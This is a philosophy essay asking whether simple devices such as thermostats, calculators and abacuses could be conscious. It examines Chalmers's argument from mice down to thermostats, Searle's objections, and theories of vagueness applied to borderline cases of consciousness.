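# Panpsychism, Functionalism and the Sentience of Simple Devices: Thermostats, Calculators and Abacuses

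## The question and the three devices

Functionalism and panpsychism are views in the philosophy of mind about what makes a thing conscious. Functionalists think it depends on what the thing's internal states do. Panpsychists treat experience as a basic feature of nature, present even in very simple things. Simple devices such as thermostats, pocket calculators and abacuses are awkward cases for both views. Anyone who thinks that humans, mice and perhaps slugs are conscious but these devices are not should be able to say what the devices lack, and philosophers have not agreed on what that is.

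People tend to be sure that some things are sentient and that others are not, but unsure about those in between. Roelofs and Buchanan (2018), in *Panpsychism, intuitions, and the great chain of being*, rank things by how sure people usually are that they are sentient. Awake adult humans come first, with other mammals and birds just below. Most people would not know what to say about fish and flies, which come next. Trees and bacteria rank lower still, and almost everyone is sure that rocks and tables are not sentient.

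### Consciousness and sentience

A system is conscious, in the sense used here, when there is something it is like to be that system. The phrase comes from Thomas Nagel's 1974 paper "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, writes that being a bat probably feels like something, whereas being a stone probably feels like nothing. Consciousness in this sense is also called "experience" or "phenomenal consciousness".

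This points to the concept more than it defines it. Birch (2024), in *The Concept of Sentience*, a chapter of *The Edge of Sentience*, calls the concept "unstable common ground", because every richer definition brings in assumptions that some researchers reject. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points to it by example, contrasting experiences such as seeing a colour, feeling a pain and dreaming with processes we don't experience, such as making red blood cells in the bone marrow. Birch adds to the second list the tiny corrections of grip that a person makes while holding a cup. That example is relevant to thermostats because it shows that automatic regulation can happen inside a conscious human without being experienced.

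Sentience is narrower than consciousness. A sentient being can have experiences that feel good or bad to it, as when a burn hurts a mouse. This pleasantness or unpleasantness is called valence. Birch mentions a speculation by Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka that the earliest nerve nets had a contentless raw feeling, something like static on a television. An animal with only that feeling would be conscious without being sentient, unless the static also felt good or bad. Usage of the word varies. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, notes that some writers apply "sentience" to any felt experience, and Seth avoids the word partly because others use it for mere responsiveness. A thermostat is sentient by definition in that last sense, but this doesn't show that it feels anything.

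### The regress argument

The argument that presses the question has a simple form:

1. An awake adult human is conscious.
2. A series of systems leads from that human down to a thermostat, and each member is only slightly simpler than the one before.
3. If any member of the series is conscious, so is the next.
4. Therefore the thermostat is conscious.

The argument is valid. If one member of the series is conscious, premise 3 implies that the next is too, and applying the premise enough times implies that the last member is conscious. Each application seems plausible because it is hard to believe that so small a difference could eliminate experience entirely.

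Roelofs and Buchanan trace a closely related argument, the "continuity argument", back to two nineteenth-century writers, William James and William Clifford. Human evolution and the growth of a foetus are both gradual. If panpsychism is false, there should have been a moment when the most advanced non-conscious thing gave way to the least advanced conscious one, but no moment looks like a good candidate. Thermostats appear in neither process, so a defender of premise 2 has to describe the missing members of the regress to a thermostat.

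Shevlin (2015), in *Trivial Realisation Argument*, reaches a conclusion about similar devices without using a series. He argues that many current theories of consciousness, at least on their face, imply consciousness in artificial systems that a computer scientist could easily build. His argument depends on the conditions the theories state, so someone who rejects premise 3 still has to answer it.

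Few people deny premise 1, although Keith Frankish holds that phenomenal consciousness, strictly speaking, does not exist. Anyone who grants premises 1 and 2 has three options. They can accept the conclusion. They can draw a line, which means that at some step a conscious system is next to a slightly simpler one with no experience. Or they can allow a blurred border, so that some members of the series are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not.

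A blurred border and a gradual dimming are different but easy to confuse. *A Clash of Perspectives on Panpsychism*, in Nautilus, contrasts a light that suddenly switches off as organisms get simpler with one that fades but never goes out. A very dim experience is still definitely an experience, so the fading light is a way of accepting the conclusion. Drawing a line also allows for degrees. Godfrey-Smith describes the common view of sentience as on or off at the bottom, with one or many gradients above that point.

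### What the two theories say about the steps

Functionalism is the doctrine that a state's role, not its material, makes it the mental state it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses pain as a deliberately simplified example. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of the state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. If a silicon-based Martian has a state with that role, the Martian is in pain. So a functionalist who denies that a thermostat has a mental state has to find a role that nothing in the thermostat plays, and cannot rely on the fact that it is made of metal and plastic.

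The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* defines panpsychism as the view that mentality is fundamental and ubiquitous in the natural world. In the entry's example, a panpsychist holds that a rock's fundamental parts have experience, but need not hold that the rock does. Roelofs and Buchanan distinguish "universalist" panpsychists, who hold that every whole with conscious parts is itself conscious, from "restrictive" ones, who hold that only some are. Panpsychism therefore implies that thermostats, calculators and abacuses all have parts with experience, but leaves open whether any of these devices has experience as a whole.

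### How the devices work

The sensing part of an older household thermostat is a strip of two metals, one of which expands more than the other as it warms. The strip bends as the temperature changes, and at a certain point it opens or closes an electrical contact. The contact switches a heater or cooler on or off, which changes the room's temperature and so bends the strip again.

Early functionalists, Hilary Putnam above all, described minds with a "machine table": a list of rules stating that a machine in such a state, with such an input, goes into such a next state and produces such an output. A thermostat fits the form exactly. Suppose that its heater comes on below 19 °C and goes off at 21 °C, and that its cooler comes on above 25 °C and goes off at 23 °C. (The temperatures are only an illustration.) The whole table then takes three rows, where each entry gives the next state and with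 it the output:

| Present state | Below 19 °C | 19–21 °C | 21–23 °C | 23–25 °C | Above 25 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | heat | heat | rest | rest | cool |
| Resting | heat | rest | rest | rest | cool |
| Cooling | heat | rest | rest | cool | cool |

At 20 °C, a thermostat leaves the heating on if it was already on and off if it was already off. Even this device therefore has a trace of memory, because its response depends on its previous state as well as on the room's temperature.

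A pocket calculator has keys, a display and a chip. The chip stores numbers in registers, small banks of electrical cells that are each either on or off. When a person enters 7 + 5, the chip stores the 7, records the operation, and stores the 5 separately. When the person presses equals, the chip passes both numbers through an adding circuit and shows 12. The person only presses the keys, and the chip does the rest, including the carry from the units to the tens. In *Why isn't my pocket calculator a thinking thing?*, Hauser (1993) used the calculator as a test case for thought, which is a different property from experience.

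An abacus is a frame of beads on rods. On the modern Japanese kind, each rod has one upper bead worth five and four lower beads worth one each, so it can show any digit from 0 to 9. When a rod shows 7, its upper bead is already in use, so to add 5 the user pushes that bead back (minus five) and raises one lower bead on the next rod to the left (plus ten). The frame now shows 12. The beads on one rod never move those on another, so the user has to carry by hand, following a learned rule, whereas in the calculator the chip does the carrying. Whether an abacus computes anything when nobody is using it depends on what counts as computing.

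### Counting their states

Comparing the devices requires a rule for counting their states, and Chalmers (1996) gives one in *The Conscious Mind*. He adopts Gregory Bateson's slogan that information is a difference that makes a difference. Two physical conditions of an object count as the same information state when they have the same effect along some chosen causal pathway. A light switch, for example, can sit at infinitely many positions, but these have only two effects on the lamp, so the switch has two information states. A state in a space of *n* possible states carries log₂ *n* bits.

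On this rule the thermostat has three states (heating, cooling and resting), however many positions its strip can bend into. That makes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A calculator's eight-digit register can hold 10⁸ different numbers, which is 8 × log₂ 10, or about 27 bits. A thirteen-rod decimal abacus has 10¹³ states, a hundred thousand times as many as the register, which is about 43 bits.

| Device | States | Bits | Main parts | What it does unaided |
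|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 3 | 1.6 | a strip, contacts, wiring | switches, and so heats or cools a room |
| Calculator (one register) | 10⁸ | 27 | thousands of transistors | finishes a sum after a keystroke |
| Abacus (13 rods) | 10¹³ | 43 | 65 beads in a frame | nothing |

These figures depend on which states and which pathway we count. A calculator that can add must hold two numbers and a record of the pending operation. Two eight-digit registers and a choice among four operations give 4 × 10¹⁶ states, or about 55 bits, which puts the calculator ahead of the abacus. The thermostat's pathway runs from the strip to the heater without passing through a person, while the abacus's runs through the user's eyes and fingers. A bead's position makes a difference only because the user reads it as a digit.

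Seth warns that information theory can describe almost anything, whether or not it processes information, so a large number of bits doesn't show that a thing is processing any. Forty-four coins lying on a table, each heads or tails, carry more bits than the abacus.

### Several meanings of "simpler"

Which of the three devices is simplest depends on the measure. The thermostat has the fewest states and probably the fewest parts, but it acts on its surroundings and responds to the result, while the abacus, with its 43 bits, stays as the last user left it. The calculator has by far the most parts and does the most internal work, but it affects the world only through its display. The sequence from human to mouse, slug, thermostat, calculator and abacus therefore doesn't get simpler in the same respect at every step. Premise 2 of the regress argument needs a fixed meaning for "slightly simpler",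 and the argument fails if that meaning changes between steps.

Roelofs and Buchanan's ranking doesn't depend only on the number of parts. It puts people in deep, dreamless sleep on a level with trees and jellyfish, though a sleeping brain has as many parts as a waking one. Chalmers argues in his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"* that complexity as such is never the relevant property. Life needs complexity because adaptation and reproduction need it. If consciousness needs complexity, that will also be because some further property requires it, and we have to say which. The main arguments about simple devices rely on different properties.

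Chalmers moves down from mice to thermostats by ranking systems by how many distinctions they make and use to control their behavior. A thermostat makes one or two, but an abacus that no one is using makes none, so it isn't a lower step on that scale.

Arguments over borderline cases usually concern whether adding one element to a system of *n* elements could make it sentient. Arguments from tiny networks also concern the number of elements, but specifically how few units, in the right arrangement, can meet a theory's stated conditions. Shevlin uses a looser measure, which is how easily somebody could build the system.

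The thought experiment of running a whole mind on an abacus relies on the simplicity of each operation, which only moves a bead along a rod. The whole system would still be large, because it would need vastly more than thirteen rods. Disputes over whether an object computes instead concern how much the object does by itself, including what it would have done with other inputs. By that measure, the abacus is by far the simplest of the three devices, regardless of what it stores.

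Integrated information theory instead ties consciousness to the causal power that a system has over itself as a whole. A device with many parts can score zero on this measure if the parts do not act back on one another.

By simple things, panpsychists mean fundamental ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Leibniz's monads, his basic substances, as "absolutely simple", and his modern successors leave it to physicists to determine whether the basic entities are particles, fields or something else. By that standard, a thermostat is complex because it has trillions upon trillions of parts.

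The number of conditions a device works to maintain matters more than its number of parts in deciding whether it could want something or suffer. The thermostat maintains one condition, the temperature of a room, while the calculator and the abacus maintain none.

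## Chalmers's argument from the mouse to the thermostat

The philosopher Dan Lloyd tried to understand consciousness by looking at very small systems. His paper "What is it Like to Be a Net?" uses connectionist networks, sets of simple units that pass signals to one another along weighted connections, as models of conscious experience. One of them was NETtalk, which learned to turn written English into speech sounds. Chalmers admired the project, but in his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"* he thought it faint-hearted to stop at a network. He wrote that the really interesting question was what it is like to be a thermostat.

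Chalmers was partly teasing, but the comparison is close. A thermostat and a small network both take an input, transform it in a simple nonlinear way and produce an output. If we can learn something about consciousness from a model with five units, we should be able to learn something from a model with one. Lloyd's "coincidence condition" also requires that the world as the system registers it be similar in structure to the world as we register it. NETtalk meets this condition because it captures the important distinctions among English speech sounds, and a thermostat similarly captures the distinction between hot and cold.

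The devices do differ in how they store information. NETtalk spreads each item over many units, and each unit helps to store many items. Lloyd thought this layering resembled the richness of human experience. Chalmers answers that two units could probably store information this way, and that the simplest experiences shouldn't require it. He imagines a traumatised creature that has lost every distinction except the one between hot and cold, and concludes that it would still experience both.

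This example shows that an experience can be very simple, but not that a simple system can have one. The creature is presumably an animal with most of its brain intact. Likewise, a person staring at a blank wall has a fairly plain visual experience but a very complicated visual system. To conclude that simple systems can have experiences, Chalmers also needs the premise that the complexity of an experience matches the complexity of the system that produces it. Much of his later argument relies on something like this premise.

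### Requirements that seem too strong

Chalmers's more serious reason for going below the network is that the usual requirements for consciousness seem too demanding. The traditional requirement is reportability, the ability to say what one is experiencing. Dogs and cats can't do that, but he finds it reasonable to suppose they have experiences.

A weaker requirement is that the system introspects, meaning that it thinks about its own state or at least can. This is the central condition of higher-order theories of consciousness, which hold that a mental state is conscious when a thought about that state accompanies it. Lloyd objected that this leads to an infinite regress. Chalmers disagrees, because the higher-order thought need not be conscious, so the regress stops after one step. He doubts the requirement for a different reason. We seem to experience the edges of our visual field without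 thinking about those experiences, and a dog might see perfectly well without the concepts it would need to monitor its own seeing. He concludes that introspection is part of reflective consciousness, which involves more than experience alone.

Chalmers also doubts that consciousness requires complexity, because he finds it hard to identify a further property that only a complex system could have. The essential features of the processes behind human colour vision seem to be that they tell things apart and make the result available to the whole system for controlling behaviour. A very simple system might do that, so he writes that it seems "just possible" that there is something it is like to be a net or even a thermostat.

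Chalmers's method is to take a proposed requirement for consciousness and look for an animal that doesn't meet it but that we still believe to be conscious. This works well against requirements that are too strong. But it can't show whether consciousness requires a property that every animal we are confident about has and every thermostat lacks, such as a nervous system or the ability to learn, because there are no agreed cases of consciousness simpler than a slug to serve as counterexamples.

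Lloyd did not go as far as Chalmers, conceding that NETtalk has no experience and is only a model of it. Chalmers found this harder to believe than the claim that NETtalk is conscious, because a model has to explain something. The networks might explain how a system makes distinctions and uses them to act, but even a larger network would not explain why any experience should come with this. Chalmers concluded that a theory of consciousness would have to come from somewhere else.

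### The double-aspect principle

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers argues that experience is not reducible to anything physical, but that laws of nature connect the two. He thinks one such law is that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kind of experience, whatever their material. He argues for this law by imagining a brain whose neurons are replaced one by one with silicon chips. He calls his view "nonreductive functionalism". It implies that a working silicon copy of a human brain would be conscious, but it leaves open a question he asks: "How simple can an organization be before experience vanishes?"

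To answer it he looks for a more basic law, and his candidate concerns information. An information space is a set of possible states together with the differences between them. The colours a person can experience form such a space, with three dimensions, and each particular experience of red or green is a point in it. The visual system also sorts light along three dimensions, so the same space turns up in the brain. Chalmers suggests that this is no accident, and that information has two aspects, one physical and one experiential. The proposal has two halves:

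1. Whenever someone has an experience, the experience realises an information state that the person's brain also realises physically.
2. For at least some physically realised information spaces, whenever a system is physically in one of the states, there is also an experience that realises that state.

Replacing "at least some" in the second half with "all" gives the unrestricted principle, which implies that experience exists wherever information does.

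Chalmers's argument for bringing in information starts from how a brain comes to judge that it is having a colour experience. The parts that produce speech have no access to wavelengths or firing rates, only to a position in the three-dimensional colour space. A person asked how red differs from green can therefore say only that the two are different, and that one just sees it. A system built like this would naturally come to talk of indescribable "qualities", whether or not it had any experience. Information thus explains our judgments about consciousness, and Chalmers thinks it would be an odd coincidence if consciousness itself had an entirely separate basis.

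This gives some support to the principle for creatures that make such judgments. It gives little support for applying the principle to a thermostat, because a thermostat makes no such judgments and so there is no coincidence to explain.

### The descent

Chalmers expects readers to object that information is everywhere. A compact-disc player realises information, and so does a car engine. He sees two ways to respond, which are to restrict the principle or to accept that experience is everywhere too. He explores the second in the thermostat passage.

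Chalmers begins with dogs and mice. He thinks that people who deny that a mouse has experience often confuse experience with self-consciousness. A mouse may have little sense of self, but it makes many perceptual distinctions, and he finds it natural to suppose that each distinction its visual system makes and uses corresponds to a distinction in its experience. He applies the same reasoning to lizards and fish, and then to slugs, with fewer distinctions and so a simpler experience at each step.

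If experience instead disappears somewhere in this range, while perception is still fairly complex, Chalmers says it must do so in one of two ways. It might go from complex to nothing in one step, which he finds unlikely. Or it might fade faster than perception does, so that some animals perceive a great deal but experience very little, which would be a strange mismatch.

Simple neural networks come below the slug, and the thermostat comes last. Chalmers reasons that there should be a simplest possible kind of experience before experience disappears, and that the most natural place to find it is in a system with the simplest possible perception. The thermostat's three information states would come with three experiences that differ from one another but have no further structure. He compares them to a field of experience that is all black, all white or all grey, but warns that even this attributes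 too much to the thermostat, since black and white as we know them come with a whole visual field. He writes that being a thermostat would not be very interesting, with at most something like a "flash" of experience, without thought, concepts or intelligence.

The dilemma about fish and slugs has some force, but it weakens as the systems get simpler. It is hard to believe that a rich experience could vanish in a single step, because so much would vanish at once. If a simple network has almost no experience, much less would vanish between it and a thermostat with none. Someone could therefore accept everything Chalmers says about slugs and still deny that thermostats have experience.

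The link between distinctions and experience also has exceptions in our own case. People adjust their grip on a cup without feeling it, and these adjustments rely on distinctions that guide action, just as the thermostat's do. Chalmers himself raises the general problem that most information processing in the human brain seems to be unconscious. He replies that, on the unrestricted principle, this information is experienced by some other subject associated with a part of the brain, and the person has no more access to that subject's experiences than to a stranger's. This reply is consistent, but it gives up the observation that made the link plausible, which is that some of our own distinctions come with experience, roughly those available for report and for the control of behavior in general. Whether a thermostat's one or two distinctions are like those or like the ones that guide grip remains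 open.

### Why a conscious thermostat seems absurd

Chalmers thinks that most of the resistance comes from a handful of intuitions, and that none of them survives a comparison with brains.

We can explain everything a thermostat does without mentioning consciousness, which makes it seem not to be conscious. But if Chalmers is right that experience is not reducible, a complete explanation of a brain wouldn't mention consciousness either. Brains seem more likely to be conscious only because we can still imagine consciousness in the parts we haven't explained.

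Chalmers argues that people can build a thermostat without adding consciousness to it, just as parents don't add consciousness to a child. Consciousness "comes along for free" when reproduction and development build a brain, and the same would be true of a thermostat if thermostats are conscious.

Chalmers doesn't see why it should matter in principle that thermostats aren't alive, since a disembodied silicon copy of a brain would arguably not be alive either and yet might be conscious. This argument depends on his case for the silicon brain, so a biologist who thinks that experience depends on metabolism would reject both.

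The last worry is that a thermostat has no room for a subject, someone who has the experiences. Chalmers replies that nobody finds a little person inside a brain either, and that the subject is associated with the system as a whole. We normally say that a person has experiences, not that their brain does. Chalmers thinks that, strictly speaking, we should likewise say that experiences would be associated with the thermostat, which is slightly different from saying that the thermostat has them.

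These replies mostly succeed. Finding no experience when we look inside a device is poor evidence that it has none, because we would find none by looking inside a brain either. But our own experience gives each of us reason to believe that brains produce it. We have no similar reason to believe that a thermostat has experience, so the comparison with brains removes an objection without adding evidence that it does.

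### The missing property

Chalmers challenges anyone who still finds the idea crazy to name a property that experience obviously needs and a thermostat lacks. He grants that a mouse may have some crucial ingredient that a thermostat doesn't, but says that "for my part no such property reveals itself as obvious".

John Searle, a philosopher who holds that consciousness is a biological process like digestion, reviewed the book in *Consciousness & the Philosophers* (Searle, 1997) and accused Chalmers of shifting the burden of argument. Searle says we know that brains cause consciousness through specific neurobiological structures, even if we understand these imperfectly. He concludes that anything else that causes consciousness must have causal powers at least equal to the minimum a brain needs to do so. Similarly, he says, a diesel engine must be at least as powerful as his car's petrol engine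 to drive the car as fast. He says the thermostat on his wall doesn't have enough structure to be even a remote candidate for consciousness.

Chalmers (1997), in *Response to Searle*, answers that this last claim is what they disagree about. He says that if we knew what structure consciousness needs, the mind-body problem would be half solved. He is right that Searle's principle about causal powers doesn't settle anything. The principle is true of both engines and brains, but we can measure an engine's power, while nobody knows what to measure for consciousness or what the minimum is.

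A better argument for Searle's side is that a thermostat has very little in common with the only things we know to be conscious. In a longer reply on his website, Chalmers grants that the only systems we know to be conscious are living ones with a certain kind of nervous system. He thinks this may be a reason to be agnostic about simpler systems, but not to reject the idea that they are conscious. That is fair, but an agnostic can still think they are very unlikely to be conscious.

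In his missing-property challenge, Chalmers claims only that no property the thermostat lacks is obviously necessary for consciousness. He does not claim it is obvious that no such property is necessary, which would be a much stronger claim. His challenge therefore works against someone who calls the conscious thermostat crazy, because that person claims the answer is obvious, but not against someone who merely doubts that the thermostat is conscious.

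Failing to find something can be evidence that it isn't there, but only if we would probably have found it otherwise. If a thermostat does lack something that experience needs, Chalmers's own view implies that the missing property wouldn't be obvious, because he holds that we can't work out the laws connecting physical processes with experience by examining the processes. We should therefore expect to find no obvious missing property whether or not there is one. To use invented numbers, someone might give thermostats a 1% chance of lacking nothing that experience needs and think that, if they do lack something, there is a 90% chance that it wouldn't be obvious. Learning that no missing property is obvious should then raise the 1% to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9), or about 1.1%.

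A sceptic can turn the challenge round and ask which property shared by a thermostat and a mouse is obviously *enough* for experience. Chalmers can point to information processing, but he argued against Lloyd that no account of processing explains why experience comes with it. Neither side can point to an obvious property, so the challenge mostly shows that we don't know which properties matter for experience.

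### If experience is fundamental

Chalmers has two further arguments that don't depend on anyone's failure to find a property. One is that any cut-off, where a system with *n* elements has no experience and one with *n* + 1 has some, looks arbitrary. The other starts from his view that experience is a fundamental property of nature, like mass and charge. All the other fundamental properties we know of occur in simple systems and throughout the universe. He says it would be odd if experience first appeared late in the universe's history, and only in a few complicated systems. He admits that this idea involves no contradiction, but he finds the alternative more plausible, other things being equal.

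This is a better argument than the challenge, but it depends on a premise that many philosophers reject. Someone who thinks that experience is only a matter of functional organisation has no reason to expect it to be widespread, just as they have no reason to expect digestion to be. The comparison class is also a little biased. Physicists discovered the other fundamental properties largely by studying simple systems, so it isn't surprising that simple systems have them.

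Even if the argument is sound, it supports experience in electrons at least as well as experience in thermostats. Mass is everywhere, and a thermostat's mass is the total mass of its parts, but experiences may not add up like that. Experience could be a fundamental property of every particle in a thermostat without there being anything it is like to be the whole device. To conclude that the whole device has experience, Chalmers needs the double-aspect principle to apply to the thermostat's three states.

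### Rocks and other objects

If the principle applies to thermostats without restriction, it applies nearly everywhere. Chalmers points out that a rock has information states because it expands and contracts, and that even an electron has different states. But he "would not quite say" that a rock is conscious. We pick out a thermostat as an information-processing system, so it has a standard associated information space, whereas we pick out a rock merely as an object. The rock presumably contains many systems that have experiences, but none of these experiences counts as the rock's own, just as Chalmers's experiences in his office don't count as the office's.

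The distinction seems to be more about how we describe things than about what they are like. A metal strip taken out of a thermostat and left on a shelf still bends as the room warms, but now it is just an object. On the unrestricted principle, there were experiences associated with the bending strip all along, and removing it changes which of them we would call "the thermostat's". Chalmers more or less accepts this, since he describes even his talk of the thermostat's experiences as somewhat loose.

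Searle similarly says that "thermostat" doesn't name a type of physical object. His own uses a bimetallic strip, others use mercury, and one could also pay somebody to watch a thermometer and turn the furnace on and off. Functionalists can accept this, but the hired watcher is a strange case for the unrestricted principle. The person and the furnace switch together have the same few states as the device on the wall, so under that principle they should have the same few flashes of experience, in addition to the person's own experience.

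The principle also applies to more complicated devices. Chalmers says that a compact-disc player's experience, if it had any, would probably be only a "flat" structure of bits, with nothing like the organisation that evolution has given animals, whose inner states represent the world around them. The same presumably goes for the registers of a pocket calculator. Its experience would have far more possible states than a thermostat's but would still not amount to a mind.

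### Limits on the principle

Chalmers considers restricting the principle mainly because the unrestricted version produces so many experiences, which he finds harder to accept than conscious thermostats. We can usually choose a causal pathway and divide up its effects in more than one way, and each choice gives a slightly different information space. A single brain might then contain several subjects very similar, but not identical, to the person.

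Chalmers thinks that direct availability for the overall control of behavior is too vague and too high-level a notion to appear in a basic law. The notion also presupposes that we have already picked out a whole person or brain. It is still the obvious way to restrict which information counts, since the information available in this way is the information we seem to experience.

He therefore suggests that information may come with experience only when it is amplified, so that a small difference goes on to make a large one, and that more amplification may mean more intense experience. He notes that this idea is hard to make precise and that a good deal of amplified information doesn't seem to be conscious. It also wouldn't obviously exclude thermostats, since a slight bend in a strip of metal turns on a furnace, which is amplification by any ordinary standard.

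Another option is to count only certain kinds of causation. Most of the causal activity behind human experience is constant neural firing, and Chalmers reports an intuition that experience needs some activity. A thermostat spends much of its time in one state, doing nothing. If only active causation counts, it might have an experience only when it switches states, and not the three steady experiences. But Chalmers isn't sure that there is any basic physical distinction between active and passive causation, and he says he doesn't know the answer.

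Alternatively, simple systems may have no experiences at all. They might have what Chalmers calls protophenomenal properties, which are not experiences but make up experience when suitably combined. Something fundamental would then still be spread throughout nature, in line with the argument from fundamental properties, and experience could appear gradually as systems become more complicated. However, this view posits a class of properties that nobody understands. On this view, one can also accept the argument from fundamental properties in full and deny that thermostats have any experience.

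Chalmers doesn't choose among these options. He suspects that the principle is restricted in some way and that thermostats might qualify anyway, but he allows that the right restriction could exclude them.

### How confident he is

Chalmers describes the ideas in the chapter as the most likely in the book to be entirely wrong, and thinks it "more likely than not that the key to a fundamental theory will lie elsewhere". He calls the question of panpsychism very much open, and is "much more confident of naturalistic dualism" than of panpsychism. Naturalistic dualism is his view that experience is something over and above the physical but connected to it by natural laws.

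Searle nevertheless read the book as committing Chalmers to the view that consciousness is everywhere. In his published letter, Chalmers said that he had explored panpsychism and remained agnostic about it. In his longer reply, he adds that in the thermostat pages he was working out the consequences of one version of the double-aspect principle. He says he is neutral between that version and the restricted one, and isn't committed to the principle in either form.

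This clarifies Chalmers's position rather than changing it, since the book had already said that the matter was open. Searle's reading is still understandable, because the chapter devotes several pages to defending the conscious thermostat and much less to the restrictions that might exclude it. Chalmers was already taking panpsychism seriously in 1996, although the introduction to *David Chalmers on Consciousness, the Hard Problem, and Living in a Simulation*, an episode of the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, describes this as recent. Taking panpsychism seriously doesn't commit him to a view about thermostats.

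## Whether consciousness can have borderline cases

The regress argument has the same form as an ancient puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain of sand from a heap always seems to leave a heap, so removing grains one at a time should still leave a heap when only one grain remains. Philosophers call this kind of argument a sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. It must go wrong somewhere, because a single grain isn't a heap. If "conscious" is vague in the way that "heap" is, the regress argument goes wrong for the same reason.

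A human brain has roughly 85 billion neurons, according to the introduction to *Philip Goff on Consciousness Everywhere*, a podcast episode from Preposterous Universe. If a surgeon removed them one at a time while machines kept the rest working, each step would be much smaller than the step from human to mouse or from mouse to slug. Brain 0 would be intact, brain 1 would have lost one neuron, and brain 85,000,000,000 would have none left. Brain 0 would be conscious and the last brain wouldn't, but no single removal seems enough to end consciousness.

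### What logic requires

In classical logic every statement is either true or false, so each brain in the series either is conscious or isn't. Counting from brain 0, there must be a first brain that isn't conscious, because the empty skull isn't. The brain just before it is conscious and has exactly one more neuron. Classical logic therefore refutes the premise that whenever one member of the series is conscious, so is the next, but we must then accept that some brain, perhaps brain 57,204,553,018, is the last conscious one.

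Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, distinguishes the main theories of vagueness by how much of classical logic they keep. Epistemicists keep all of it. They think there is a last conscious brain, just as there is an exact number of grains that makes a heap, but that we can't know which brain it is.

Supervaluationists keep the classical truths but give up some classical rules of inference. They think our use of a vague word leaves open several exact ways of drawing its boundary. Suppose our use of "conscious" allows the boundary to fall after any removal between the 50 billionth and the 60 billionth. Wherever we draw it, exactly one brain is the last conscious one, so it is true that there is a last conscious brain. But "brain 55 billion is the last" is true on only one of about ten billion ways of drawing the boundary, so it is neither true nor false. Critics find it strange to say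 that there is a last conscious brain when no particular brain is definitely the last.

Degree theorists hold that statements can be partly true. Suppose that the truth value of "this brain is conscious" falls evenly from 1 at brain 50 billion to 0 at brain 60 billion. Each removal then lowers the value by one ten-billionth. Under a common rule, the statement "if this brain is conscious, so is the next" falls short of full truth by the same amount. Its value is therefore 0.9999999999, which is why every step looks acceptable, even though the drops add up to 1 over ten billion steps. The theory still has an awkward boundary of its own, because some brain must be the first with a value below 1.

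### Why consciousness seems different from baldness

Borderline baldness isn't mysterious, because once we know how many hairs a man has and where they grow, whether to call him bald is only a question about a word. But even if we knew everything about the neurons in brain 55 billion, whether that brain feels anything would still seem to be a real question, and it is hard to believe that the question has no answer.

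Schwitzgebel now defends borderline cases of consciousness, but in *One reason I'm worried about my concept* (2009) he wrote that he couldn't picture one. He could picture gradual balding, or a half-melted bottle hanging partly out of a backpack, so that it was vague whether the bottle was in the bag. But if we try to imagine a snail halfway between having experience and having none, we imagine either a blank or some faint experience, and a faint experience is already an experience.

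Simon accepts that experience can be more or less intense, but denies that low intensity makes it only partly true that a creature is conscious. So a truth value of 0.5 for "this snail is conscious" would not mean that the snail's experience is half as vivid as ours.

Schwitzgebel's *Borderline consciousness* (2023) uses money to make a similar distinction. A sea anemone might have $1.50 worth of consciousness and a human a million dollars' worth, but having even a penny is different from having no money. He cites Andrew Lee's "Degrees of Consciousness" (2023) as a general discussion that maintains this distinction.

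How rich an experience is can also vary independently of how definitely it exists. The flash of experience that Chalmers considered for a thermostat would be about as poor as experience can get, but the thermostat would definitely have it. A lizard, with its elaborate vision, might be a borderline case of having quite a rich experience. So even if mice have less experience than humans, and slugs less than mice, it doesn't follow that any animal is a borderline case.

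### Chalmers's *n* and *n* + 1

The objection that any cut-off looks arbitrary depends on the feeling that consciousness is all or nothing. Written out, Chalmers's argument runs:

1. Suppose that systems with few elements have no experience and that systems with more elements have some.
2. There are no borderline cases of experience.
3. Then for some number *n*, a system with *n* elements has no experience and one with *n* + 1 has some.
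4. No number looks like the right one.
5. So we should doubt the supposition, and take seriously the idea that the simplest systems have experience too.

Without step 2, the argument would work equally well for heaps. Schwitzgebel lists *The Conscious Mind* among the works that reject borderline consciousness.

Step 4 is persuasive when *n* is large, because a law of nature that required at least 27,795,446,982 neurons for consciousness would be very odd. It is less persuasive when *n* is small, because small numbers can mark real differences. For instance, elements can act on each other only if there are at least two of them. Chalmers treated the thermostat as a network with one unit. A line between one unit and two would exclude the thermostat without relying on an arbitrary number, although we would still need a reason to think that interaction between units matters.

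### Antony and Simon against borderline cases

In *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008), Michael Antony turned the difficulty of imagining such cases into an argument about concepts. He gives four conditions for conceiving of borderline cases in general and argues that "conscious state" fails some of them. As Schwitzgebel explains the argument, anyone who grasps "bald" can picture a series of people with less and less hair. A similar series for consciousness would need some property that varies as the amount of hair does. It can't be having a point of view, because anything with a point of view is already conscious. Nor can it be having a certain brain structure, because our concept of consciousness doesn't tell us whether brain structure is what matters.

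Antony had already argued in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006) that if our concept of consciousness is both sharp and correct, then common versions of functionalism, dualism and the theory that conscious states are brain states are false. These theories all connect consciousness with complicated physical or functional properties, which normally have borderline cases.

Simon reaches the same verdict about borderline cases but thinks that Antony's conditions need repair. Taken literally, they are so weak that almost any concept meets them. Read as Antony seems to intend them, they may be so strong that even "bald" fails. Simon's own argument uses zombies, imaginary beings that are physically just like us but have no experience:

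1. Every borderline case of a word has a "positive characterization", a description that shows a competent speaker why the case is borderline. In a room of ordinary European men, "five feet ten" does this for "tall".
2. Zombies are conceivable. However much physical detail a description contains, we can't deduce from it, even with full knowledge of how to use our words, that the thing it describes has any experience.
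3. A physical description that showed why something was borderline conscious would allow us to deduce that it wasn't definitely a zombie.
4. So no physical description can show why something is a borderline case of consciousness.
5. No description of experience itself can do so either.
6. So there are no borderline cases.

This argument doesn't require zombies to be possible, so it is also a problem for materialists who admit they can conceive of zombies but think they are impossible.

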